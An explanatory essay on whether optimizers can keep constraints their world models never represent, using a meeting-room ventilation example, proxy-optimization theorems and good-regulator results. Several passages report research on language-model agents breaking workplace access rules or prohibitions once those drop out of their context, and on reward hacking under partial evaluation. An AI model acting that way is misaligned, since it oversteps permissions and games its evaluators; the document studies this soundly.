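# Whether an Optimizer Can Respect Constraints Its World Model Never Represents

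## What does it mean for a constraint to be missing from a world model?

An optimizer is a system that picks the action it predicts will score best on an objective. The objective is the quantity its designers set it to maximize or minimize, such as travel time for a route planner or energy cost for the software that runs an office building. To make these predictions, the system needs a world model, which consists of the variables it tracks and its predictions of how actions change them. A route planner's world model may include roads, speed limits and current traffic, but not the children who cross one of those roads at three in the afternoon.

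A constraint is a condition that people need the world to meet, whether or not anyone has told the optimizer about it. Control engineers often use the word more narrowly, for a limit they write into the optimization problem. The wider sense is more useful here because the trouble comes from conditions that nobody wrote in. A constraint is unrepresented when it depends on something that no variable in the world model stands for.

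Let m(x) be the model's description of the world after action x, and let J be the objective. The optimizer picks the action with the highest J(m(x)). Suppose action a keeps the constraint and action b breaks it, but the model describes their outcomes identically, so m(a) = m(b). The two actions then tie under every objective written in terms of the model's variables, so no rewriting of J will make the optimizer prefer a. It may still choose a, through luck or because something outside the calculation breaks the tie.

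When a constraint is missing from an agent's model, the agent's actions can have negative side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses this term for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and attributes them largely to incomplete models. One of its examples is a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but drenches pedestrians because its model doesn't include the effect of splashing them. Other writers also use the term for harms that the model predicts correctly but the objective gives no weight. The narrower meaning, an undesired effect that the agent's model leaves out, matters most here.

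### A meeting room for forty people

Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) in office buildings is a simple example. In many large buildings, a machine called an air handler draws in outdoor air, mixes it with air returning from the rooms, heats or cools the mixture, and blows it through ducts to zones. A zone is a room or group of rooms that the system heats and cools as one unit. A movable flap at the zone's inlet, called a damper, controls the airflow, which is the amount of air that enters per second.

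Control happens at two levels. A local controller holds one quantity at a target value, its setpoint. If the setpoint is 21 °C and the room is at 23 °C, the local controller opens the damper somewhat to let in more cool air. A supervisory controller chooses the setpoints, often for many zones at once, and leaves the local controllers to drive the equipment. An optimizer in a building usually works at the supervisory level.

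Moving air carries heat into or out of a room. If the air comes from outdoors, it also dilutes the carbon dioxide, moisture and smells that people give off. Recirculated air can cool a room as well as fresh air can, but it doesn't provide this dilution.

Suppose an optimizing supervisory controller sets the airflow in a meeting room for 40 people. It minimizes the sum of two penalties, one for deviating from 21 °C and one for fan energy. Its world model predicts the temperature and fan energy for each airflow it might request. The model has no variable for fresh air, either as outdoor air per person or as the carbon dioxide level in the room. The missing constraint is that the people in the room need fresh air.

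### Why the controller might neglect fresh air

Change the set-up a little and the same neglect can have four different causes, each with its own repair.

The model may predict carbon dioxide while the objective gives it no weight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known illustration. A robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and it will probably knock over a vase that stands in the way. The robot may have an excellent model of the vase, but an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest. Strictly speaking, the world model represents the constraint in this case, so the fix is to add a term to the objective.

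A constraint can also be missing because the model does not use data that exist. For example, a carbon dioxide sensor may send its readings to a log that maintenance staff check but the controller does not use. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tests assistants that run on large language models in similar office situations. In one, an employee asks the assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, but one of the three files is a headcount-planning document that only personnel staff and managers may see. The company's systems record this restriction, but the assistant's view of the folder does not show it. Wu and Gong gave five models 60 risky requests each, and 90% to 98% of them ended in a real violation. The models had standing instructions to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the violation rate. *Implicit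 Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) describes a gentler test, in which an agent could discover the unstated requirement by exploring a simulated environment. The best of 16 models still passed only 48.3% of the scenarios.

A third possibility is that the vocabulary has no word for the thing. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, include this in a list of six ways in which a goal can end up underspecified. A planning model describes the possible states of the world, the starting state and what each action does. If its vocabulary cannot express some side effect, then even a person who sees the side effect coming cannot make avoiding it part of the goal, "at least not in a direct way". (Their list also contains a failure of another kind, where the variable exists and the model's prediction about it is wrong.)

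In *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, Pilone and Bucchioni (2026) simulated a spacecraft that inspects another object in orbit, choosing among 30 viewpoints around it. When the spacecraft stops thrusting, it saves fuel but drifts to positions between viewpoints, which a viewpoint-only encoding cannot represent. A planner with that encoding kept computing each move from the last viewpoint it had steered for, and it entered the forbidden zone around the target in 32.5% of episodes. Better position sensors alone would not have helped, because the encoding could not represent the positions they measured.

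Finally, the system may have no way to sense the quantity. The meeting room has no carbon dioxide sensor, no people counter and no measurement of outdoor air. Saisubramanian and colleagues treat observability as a separate property that ranges from full to none, and they note that a robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without any information that scratches are bad. A system can also represent a quantity it doesn't sense. A controller with no carbon dioxide sensor could still estimate the level from the meeting calendar, provided its model had a variable for it.

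### What "respecting" a constraint can mean

On a mild afternoon with six people in the meeting room, there may be plenty of fresh air whatever airflow the controller picks, so the constraint happens to hold. If an engineer fits a mechanical stop that keeps the supply of outdoor air from falling below what forty people need, the constraint holds in every situation that may arise in the room, although the controller's calculation still contains nothing about fresh air. If the controller instead predicts carbon dioxide and rejects a low airflow because of that prediction, the constraint holds because the agent takes account of it.

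People use "respect" for all of these, but they are different properties, not degrees of one. A controller that takes account of carbon dioxide can still fail where the mechanical stop would have held, because it may predict carbon dioxide badly or accept more of it to save energy. Someone worried about stale air should therefore mostly want the guarantee, but to decide whether to trust the same software in the next building, where there may be no stop, one needs to know what the software takes into account.

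A record without violations does not show whether an agent still represents a constraint. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, tested five language-model agents on legitimate jobs in a simulated workplace, such as sorting a mailbox without deleting messages. In some runs, the software replaced the agent's history with a summary that kept the task but dropped the prohibitions. Some runs also included a tool that could do what was prohibited. Without that tool, the agents never committed a violation, whether or not the prohibitions were still in view. When the tool was available and the prohibitions were gone, the violation rate reached 55% in the main study. A narrower comparison over four kinds of task found a rate of 87% when the summary left out the prohibitions and 0% when it kept them.

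In the runs without the dangerous tool, agents committed no violations even though their working information no longer contained the limit, so those runs alone would not have shown that it was missing. The absence of violations with the prohibition in place is better evidence, because changing only that text changed the behavior. The largest test that restored the prohibition also found no violations, but it covered only ten kinds of task in a simulator, far fewer situations than an agent may meet.

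### Frame, qualification and ramification

Researchers in logic-based AI met a version of this difficulty decades before the example of the robot and the vase. They wanted programs to deduce the results of actions from sentences about the world, and three problems got in the way. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, states them as questions: what stays true when an agent acts (the frame problem), what must change (the ramification problem), and when it is reasonable to assume that the action will succeed (the qualification problem).

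The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* explains the first with an example about paint. A program is given two rules: painting an object changes its color, and moving an object changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the program can't deduce that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changed its color. Adding a sentence for every such non-effect would fix this, but M actions and N properties would need nearly M × N sentences. The usual solution is a default rule, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Logicians have made versions of this work, and the entry considers the technical problem more or less solved.

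The solution depends on the ontology, the vocabulary of objects and properties used to describe the world. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. In that vocabulary, switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. The logic does not supply the right vocabulary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* reports no known systematic account of how to choose the variables, and compares the choice to the one a statistician makes when selecting variables.

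John McCarthy's qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything an action requires. Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and match in size, and McCarthy points out in *Circumscription* that however long the list grows, anyone can think of another requirement. *Reasoning About Action II*, by Ginsberg and Smith, divides the problem into three difficulties: the language may be unable to express some condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, and there may be too many to check. The paper addresses the last two and sets aside the first, which is the difficulty an unrepresented constraint poses.

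In their ramification example, a living room has two air ducts in the floor, and the room becomes stuffy if objects block both. The stated result of putting the television on a duct is only that the television is now there. Stuffiness follows from a separate rule that links blocked ducts to stuffy air. Without that rule and the word "stuffy", the model would show no flaw in a household robot's plan to put objects on both ducts, even though the room would still become stuffy.

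Winslett borrows the room example to show that a method's predictions can depend on which facts the description states explicitly. Suppose a newspaper covers one duct and the robot puts the television on the other. If the description states that the room is not stuffy, Ginsberg and Smith's method allows two outcomes: the newspaper flies off its duct, or the room becomes stuffy. If that statement is omitted, the method allows only the stuffy room, even though the statement still follows from the rest of the description. Winslett argues that the method does not distinguish the state of the world from the description of it.

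### Fix the objective, or fix the representation

Amodei and colleagues mention the frame problem in a footnote to their discussion of side effects, but they explain side effects differently. They classify accidents by where the design went wrong, and they attribute side effects to a wrong objective. The designer who asked for the box to be moved wanted it moved "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but did not say so. Harm would follow even with unlimited data and perfect learning. They list an "insufficiently expressive model" as a separate source of accidents. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, likewise begin by observing that people usually want a goal pursued within implicit safety constraints. The argument for this emphasis is simple and, as far as it goes, correct, because knowing about a side effect does not change an agent's decisions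 if its objective gives that effect no weight.

Saisubramanian and colleagues argue that a system with a perfectly good objective can still cause side effects if it lacks relevant knowledge. For example, self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The objective was fine, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward startles the birds. Engineers later added it.

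The strongest evidence for this side comes from satellite simulations. Pilone and Bucchioni trained one agent that learns its own world model, with a penalty for fuel in its reward. It burned several times as much fuel as their best learning agent, and tuning the reward did not fix this. When they probed the learned model, they found that cutting thrust by 72% barely changed its predicted return. The objective penalized fuel use, but the model had discarded that information. This is one simulated task, and fuel use there is penalized rather than subject to a safety limit, but it is a clear case of a correct objective paired with a model that lacks the information needed to act on it.

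Changing the objective can still help when the representation is poor. In the same study, a learning agent whose encoding did not distinguish safe drifts from unsafe ones was penalized for collisions, and it learned to drift in only 1.3% of its decisions. It used 12.6 meters per second of fuel (engineers measure fuel by the change in speed it produces), compared with 3.4 for a planner that drifted freely. Wu and Gong found a partial gain from adding information instead. Giving their assistants the company's rules, but not the facts about particular files and people, cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. The rules helped the models guess better, but even the best of the five still broke policy a quarter of the time.

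Some cases fit either account. The splashing car has no prediction about wet pedestrians and no penalty for them, and adding only one of these would still leave the pedestrians wet. The deleted prohibitions in Tencent's experiment were both information about the workplace and part of the agents' instructions. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the prediction or the penalty is more often missing. Klassen and colleagues expect that general-purpose models learned from data may have very large vocabularies. Where they do, the model already includes the vase, and the objective is what needs to change. A building controller, by contrast, usually has a short list of variables that an engineer chose, so one can check whether fresh air is on it.

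## What happens to a quantity the optimizer does not track?

Suppose the engineer checks the controller's list of variables and fresh air is not on it. The controller may still push fresh air to an extreme, even though nothing in its calculation gives a reason to change it. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who expects that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

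In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value, and more of any attribute is always better. Raising any attribute uses some of a shared, limited resource. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. A person gives a robot a proxy for what people want, which is an objective that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The robot moves the world through a series of achievable states and, in the long run, pushes the proxy as high as the resource limit allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about its route.

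By Theorem 1, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute ended above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have reached the maximum.

### Four attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer settles for a proxy of revenue plus engagement.

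In an example where every floor is 0, all four attributes start at 5, so their squares already add up to 100. The robot maximizes its proxy by setting revenue and engagement to √50 each, or about 7.07, and the other two attributes to 0. This raises the proxy from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the true total from 20 to 14.1.

That start makes the proxy look a little worse than it should, because 20 is the highest total the limit allows and any change was bound to lower it. In the published example, the service begins with high diversity and well-being, and optimizing the proxy helps for a while. The same thing happens here if revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two start at 7. As the robot shifts the resource across evenly, the total first climbs from 16 to 20, so anyone judging by early results would think the proxy was a good one. The total then drops back to 16 once the two pairs have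 swapped values, and ends at 14.1. The last step does by far the most harm relative to its gain, since it raises the proxy only from 14 to 14.1 and removes the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being.

### How bad can it get?

The floors limit the damage in this example. Theorem 2 concerns what happens when they are low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the set of states that the resource limit allows and that people would rate at some level u or better. Their condition is that this set is compact for every u, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or makes the world worse than u. If the condition holds, every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, because optimization will end at or below any given level of value if the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy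 cannot do unlimited harm. The condition tends to hold when each attribute is worth less and less, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it there is.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because the floors may not be low. Suppose people value the sum of happiness x and beauty y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, both floors are 0, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximizing the proxy lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 if x and y both start at 3, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if they both start at 2. The condition is too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, and proxies can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

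Neth offers two conditions instead. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best achievable state, at least one missing attribute is above its floor. When it holds, Theorem 1 implies that maximizing the proxy doesn't lead to a best state. Actual Balance holds if some missing attribute is above its floor now and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. In that case, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than when they started. The content service meets Actual Balance if all attributes start at 5, because the total starts at 20 and cannot exceed 17.3 once diversity is 0. If they all start at 3, the condition fails, and maximizing the proxy improves the total from 12 to 14.1.

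Actual Balance is the more useful test for an engineer, who can ask whether the building would be worse than it is today if the neglected quantity were at its lowest. But Neth points out that these are long-run results, so the engineer can't use them to predict how soon the building would get worse without further assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

The theorems also assume that the optimizer gives a missing attribute no weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) relaxes this assumption. Its agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which are evaluated. The agent's behavior depends partly on the evaluation and partly on its own adoption of its designers' aims. Under these assumptions, unevaluated qualities never get more effort than they would in the best allocation, and they generally get less.

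Suppose two qualities matter equally, each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, and an evaluation that covers only one of them accounts for half of the agent's behavior. The evaluated quality then gets 80% of the effort and the other 20%, although an even split would be best. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the model gives unevaluated qualities a lower weight from the outset. Still, it shows that an agent with partial concern for an unevaluated quality can give it too little effort rather than none.

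### The airflow in the meeting room

To simplify the calculation, we assume that 40 people have been in the meeting room long enough for the carbon dioxide level to settle, and that all the air supplied to the room comes from outdoors and mixes evenly with the air already there. Keeping the room at 21 °C takes 300 liters of air per second (L/s). Each person needs 10 L/s of outdoor air, so 40 people need 400 L/s. Fan power rises with the cube of the airflow. The penalty for a warm room is steep enough that the controller won't supply less air than cooling requires. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.

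The controller picks 300 L/s, which cuts the fan's power to (300/400)³, or 42%, of its power at 400 L/s. If each person breathes out 0.005 L/s of carbon dioxide, 40 people add 0.2 L/s. Once the level has settled, the air leaving the room must carry away as much as people add, so the excess over the outdoor level is 0.2 divided by the airflow. This excess is 500 parts per million (ppm) at 400 L/s and 667 ppm at 300 L/s. The controller still meets its temperature target exactly, and its record contains no sign of a problem.

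The same two formulas cover other conditions in the room:

| Situation | Airflow (L/s) | Fan power (400 L/s = 100%) | CO₂ above outdoor level (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot afternoon, more cooling needed | 450 | 142% | 444 |
| Enough fresh air for 40 people | 400 | 100% | 500 |
| The basic example | 300 | 42% | 667 |
| Same cooling with colder supply air | 240 | 22% | 833 |
| Cool day, little cooling needed | 150 | 5% | 1,333 |

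The temperature penalty keeps the supply of fresh air from falling below 300 L/s, because the air that people breathe also cools them and less of it would make the room too warm. The supply might fall to zero if, as Theorem 1 assumes, the robot could lower a missing attribute without affecting the others. Real air handlers mix in recirculated air, which weakens the protection that the temperature penalty gives.

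### When leaving something out does no harm

On the hot afternoon in the table, the controller supplies more fresh air than the room needs, although it has no variable for fresh air. Economists would call cooling and ventilation complements here. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as complements if effort on one makes further effort on the other easier, and as substitutes if it makes it harder. Once the fan has delivered 450 L/s for cooling, ventilation takes no extra effort. Wang and Huang allow that an unevaluated quality can "free-ride" on effort spent on a related one, though they expect some shortfall unless the two are perfectly correlated.

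The optimizer can also break such a link, as the weather did on the cool day. Suppose the controller can choose the temperature of the supply air as well as its flow. Cooling is proportional to the airflow times the temperature difference between the room and the supply air, so if 300 L/s at 13 °C holds the room at 21 °C, 240 L/s at 11 °C does the same. Ignoring the energy needed to chill the air further, the controller will choose the colder air, because the fan then uses 22% of the power it needs at 400 L/s. At this lower airflow, the excess carbon dioxide rises to 833 ppm. Neth makes the general point that two features may be correlated until someone optimizes one of them hard.

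New controls give an optimizer more ways to affect quantities it does not track. Wang and Huang count these for AI agents that use software tools. If each tool adds one thing that can go well or badly, and each pair of tools adds another, ten tools give 55 things to check and 20 give 210. The share that evaluation covers shrinks toward zero unless evaluation effort grows as fast as the number of pairs. Many pairs won't interact in practice, but if a fixed fraction do, the count still grows with the square of the number of tools.

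A missing quantity is also fairly safe if it doesn't share a resource with anything in the objective. Some people care about the color of the meeting room's walls, but repainting them would not cool the room or save fan energy. The proof of Theorem 1 fails at its first step here because giving up the color frees nothing the optimizer could use. The vase in the robot's path, by contrast, occupied floor the robot could use to reach its goal sooner.

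Sometimes a missing attribute does compete for the resource but adds less value per unit than the tracked attribute. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of the resource always adds twice as much value when it goes to y. Maximizing the proxy pushes x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 predicts, and this also maximizes the true value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell themselves remark that the outcome of Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal".

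The optimizer cannot affect some other quantities. No setting of the damper changes the traffic noise outside, for example. How much this protects people depends on how capable the optimizer is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat the role of capability mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They note that it is unclear whether the harmful scenarios in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work are easy to avoid, and they look for conditions under which a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe. In their setting, random behavior is fairly harmless because bringing about an extreme outcome takes skill.

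For a highly capable agent, they prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of alternatives the agent needs in case it can't reach that outcome. They suggest a software-writing agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. The proof relies on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Human preferences are probably more regular than either version assumes, so the bound may overstate the difficulty.

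Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about people's preferences can yield an objective that improves on uninformed behavior, provided the agent optimizes it only gently. In the content service that began with high diversity and well-being, this would mean stopping near the point where all four attributes are 5. But the proxy is still rising there, so it does not indicate when to stop.

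### Missing from the objective or missing from the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their theorems about an incomplete objective and place no limit on what the robot can predict. The robot might forecast diversity and well-being perfectly while driving both to zero. The theorems are relevant to unrepresented constraints because anything missing from the world model is also missing from the objective.

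However, the theorems assume that the optimizer reaches the proxy's maximum, and a poor model can prevent that. If the controller's model overestimates the heat in the meeting room and calls for 400 L/s of cooling air, people will get enough fresh air by accident. A controller that learns by trial and error is less likely to oversupply air for long. It tries a lower airflow, gets a better score and keeps the change, without predicting how the airflow affects the people in the room.

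Including every attribute in the objective does not guarantee a good outcome either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that increase with every attribute people value but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, when the attributes are bounded, optimizing some proxy of this kind drives the true value down to a given level or lower if and only if some efficient state has a true value that low.

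In the content service, a state with revenue at 10 and everything else at 0 is efficient, with a total of 10. An objective that weights revenue 100 times as heavily as each other attribute leads to nearly the same state. The other three attributes end at about 0.1 each and the total at about 10.3, which is worse than the 14.1 reached by leaving two attributes out entirely. Cross and colleagues show that such proxies exist but say they have not estimated how likely training is to produce one.

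For an attribute that the model already contains, the designer can at least correct the weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose another repair, in which the robot maximizes the proxy while holding all unmentioned attributes at their starting values. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, provided the proxy values the mentioned attributes as people do when the rest stay fixed. If all four attributes of the content service start at 3, unrestricted optimization of revenue and engagement brings the total to 14.1. With diversity and well-being held at 3, revenue and engagement rise to 6.4 each and the total reaches 18.8.

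But the robot can hold diversity at 3 only if something measures or predicts diversity, and the designer left it out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a "presumably large and unknown set of attributes", and they point to early work on impact measures, which penalize change in general. They also consider having a person revise the proxy as results come in. Neth objects that their method for this requires someone to measure every feature and how much it matters in each state.

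The controller in the meeting room can't hold fresh air constant on its own, because its model contains nothing that changes when the fresh air does. An engineer could fix the airflow at 400 L/s, but then the engineer is keeping track of the fresh air, and the controller can no longer choose the airflow.

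## Must a system model a constraint in order to keep it?

When the engineer fixes the meeting room's airflow at 400 L/s, the people in it get enough fresh air even though the controller has no variable for fresh air. This seems to show that a system can keep a constraint without modeling it. But according to an influential view in control theory and AI, anything that controls part of the world well must contain a model of it, and several theorems appear to support this view.

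### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, consider a regulator that responds to the state of a system, as an airport's control tower responds to the aircraft around it. The regulator's action and the system's state together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes are spread, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

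Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators takes one action in each state of the system. Suppose a regulator randomizes between two actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less spread out, so this regulator is not among the most successful. The most successful regulators therefore randomize, if at all, only among actions with the same result, and the simplest of them does not randomize.

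Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because the system's states map to the regulator's actions. They conclude that model-making has changed from "optional to compulsory". They concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismiss these as unnecessarily complex.

Critics object mainly to this use of the word "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator would count as a model if it received the system's state and passed it on. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator could take the same action in every state and still count as one. For example, if one airflow suits a room in every state, a damper rusted at that setting would count as a model of the room.

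The proof also assumes that the regulator has complete information about the system's state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Low entropy is an odd standard of success, because a heater stuck on full that holds a room at a steady 35 °C would meet it.

Wentworth first repairs the theorem by letting the regulator have incomplete information and maximize expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probability. If two sensor readings imply the same probabilities for the system's state, the same action is best for both. So the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it calculated those probabilities and acted on them alone. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a corresponding result for entropy, but notes that such results describe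 only how a regulator responds to its inputs and do not determine its internal structure.

Wentworth has another version that does apply to the internal structure. Suppose a controller reads its sensors overnight, can store only a short summary of the readings, and learns in the morning which of many possible jobs it must do. Suppose also that whenever two sets of readings imply different probabilities for the state of the building, the best action differs for at least one possible job. Then the shortest summary that allows the best action on every job carries exactly the same information as those probabilities.

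Most people would accept such a summary as a model, but the result depends on a long and varied list of jobs. If fresh air makes no difference to any of them, the shortest summary leaves it out.

### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. Informally, the principle is that a good controller contains a copy of the process that generates the signal it must follow or cancel.

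For example, suppose a room loses 2 kW of heat on a cold day, and its heater supplies 1 kW for each degree the room is below its setpoint. The heater supplies 2 kW only while the room is two degrees too cold. (This ignores the slightly lower heat loss of a cooler room.) Raising the heater's response to 4 kW per degree cuts the shortfall to half a degree, but no finite increase removes it.

Engineers remove the shortfall with an integrator, which adds up the error over time and sets the heat in proportion to the total. When the room reaches its setpoint, the total stops changing and the heater keeps supplying 2 kW, although the error is zero. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives the integrator as the familiar example of an internal model. The integrator models a constant signal, so to cancel a heat loss that rises and falls every day, the controller would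 also need a component that oscillates with the same period.

Wonham's general proof makes four main assumptions:

- The whole system settles into a fixed pattern of behavior from any starting point.
- Regulation is perfect in that pattern, so the error is zero.
- The controller receives outside input only when there is an error.
- The outside process is detectable, which means that any difference in its state eventually makes a difference to the controller.

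Once the error is zero, the controller receives no more input, but it still has to match a signal that may be changing. It can do this only if its internal states go through the same sequence as the process that generates the signal. That matching sequence is the "model". In the heater, it is one stored number that doesn't describe the weather or the windows.

Perfect regulation is a demanding assumption, and many constraints don't require it. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the argument fails if there is noise and the target includes a margin for error. To keep a room between 19 °C and 25 °C while people come and go, a controller has to keep reacting to its sensor even when the temperature is acceptable, which violates the assumption about outside input. The classical version also requires each state of the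 outside process to occur with exactly one state of everything else, which Baltieri and colleagues consider hard to justify in practice.

The detectability assumption matters most for unrepresented constraints. *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* suggests treating two states of the world as one if they always produce the same sequence of controller states, since the controller must act identically in both. This is reasonable for describing a controller that already succeeds, because the same actions evidently work in both states. But merging the states hides the difficulty if the question is whether a controller can succeed, since one state may require an action that the other forbids.

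### What a capable agent must have learned

Recent theorems about AI agents use a stricter meaning of "model" than Conant and Ashby did. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that has to make good decisions after someone changes its environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to make good decisions without experimenting on the patients.

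The theorem assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible under every change in a broad class, including changes that force any one variable to a chosen value. Richens and Everitt prove that, apart from finely tuned exceptions, such an agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model, a graph of which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. The model's errors shrink to zero as the agent approaches the best possible performance.

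However, the reconstruction covers only variables that influence the agent's objective. In the meeting room, the number of people affects the temperature because bodies give off heat, so a controller that copes with every change would have to learn about people as heat sources. Carbon dioxide influences neither temperature nor fan energy, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the controller to learn about it. (Strictly, the proof covers only decisions that don't affect the objective by changing the environment, as airflow does. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to those that do.)

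Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent observes the state completely. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is its failure rate. A "model" here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

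To extract this estimate, an observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The agent can try the action 50 times and see the next state at most k times, or try it 50 times and see that state more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely. If its choice switches when k reaches about 15, then P is about 15/50, or 0.3. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate is at most

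√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 51 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.105 when P is 0.5 and at most 0.021 when P is 0.01. The second bound is about twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about whether the event can happen. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent need not learn some rare transitions. This is a serious gap for safety because many violations are rare.

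In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, fairly accurate models were recovered even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But the theorem shows only that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. It also assumes that the agent can tell all states apart, an assumption that fails when the agent doesn't represent a constraint.

Others have relaxed this assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state and to agents that randomize, and its proof needs far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. It shows that an agent that can't observe everything needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about the hidden part. The proof treats predictions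 as bets and shows that the agent must draw distinctions where a wrong bet would lower its score, though it can ignore differences that never affect the score.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. These theorems give a reason to expect that an agent models fresh air if it does well at many tasks in which fresh air matters, but no such reason for an agent trained on temperature and energy alone.

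### Thermostats and doorstops

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C also keeps the water pipes in the room from freezing, though it has no variable for pipes or ice. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues that a room thermostat regulates the temperature "without modelling or learning anything", and that the theorem is no use for understanding such devices. The post's author agrees that the theorem is probably useless for most practical control, but defends it as a toy model for studying agents.

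The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued more generally that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can come from constant sensing and acting without internal representations. Richens and colleagues reject this for agents with long-range goals but prove it for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can be optimal while its behavior reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities.

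Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to reconcile the two sides by redefining what it means to have a model. They start with a set of good states of the agent and its environment together, such as all those in which a room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if it and its environment never leave some collection of these good states once they are in it.

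Each internal state of the agent occurs with certain environment states in that collection. An observer can treat the full list of those environment states as the agent's belief about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings. Like a careful reasoner's beliefs based on the same information, they never rule out a possibility that later turns out to be true.

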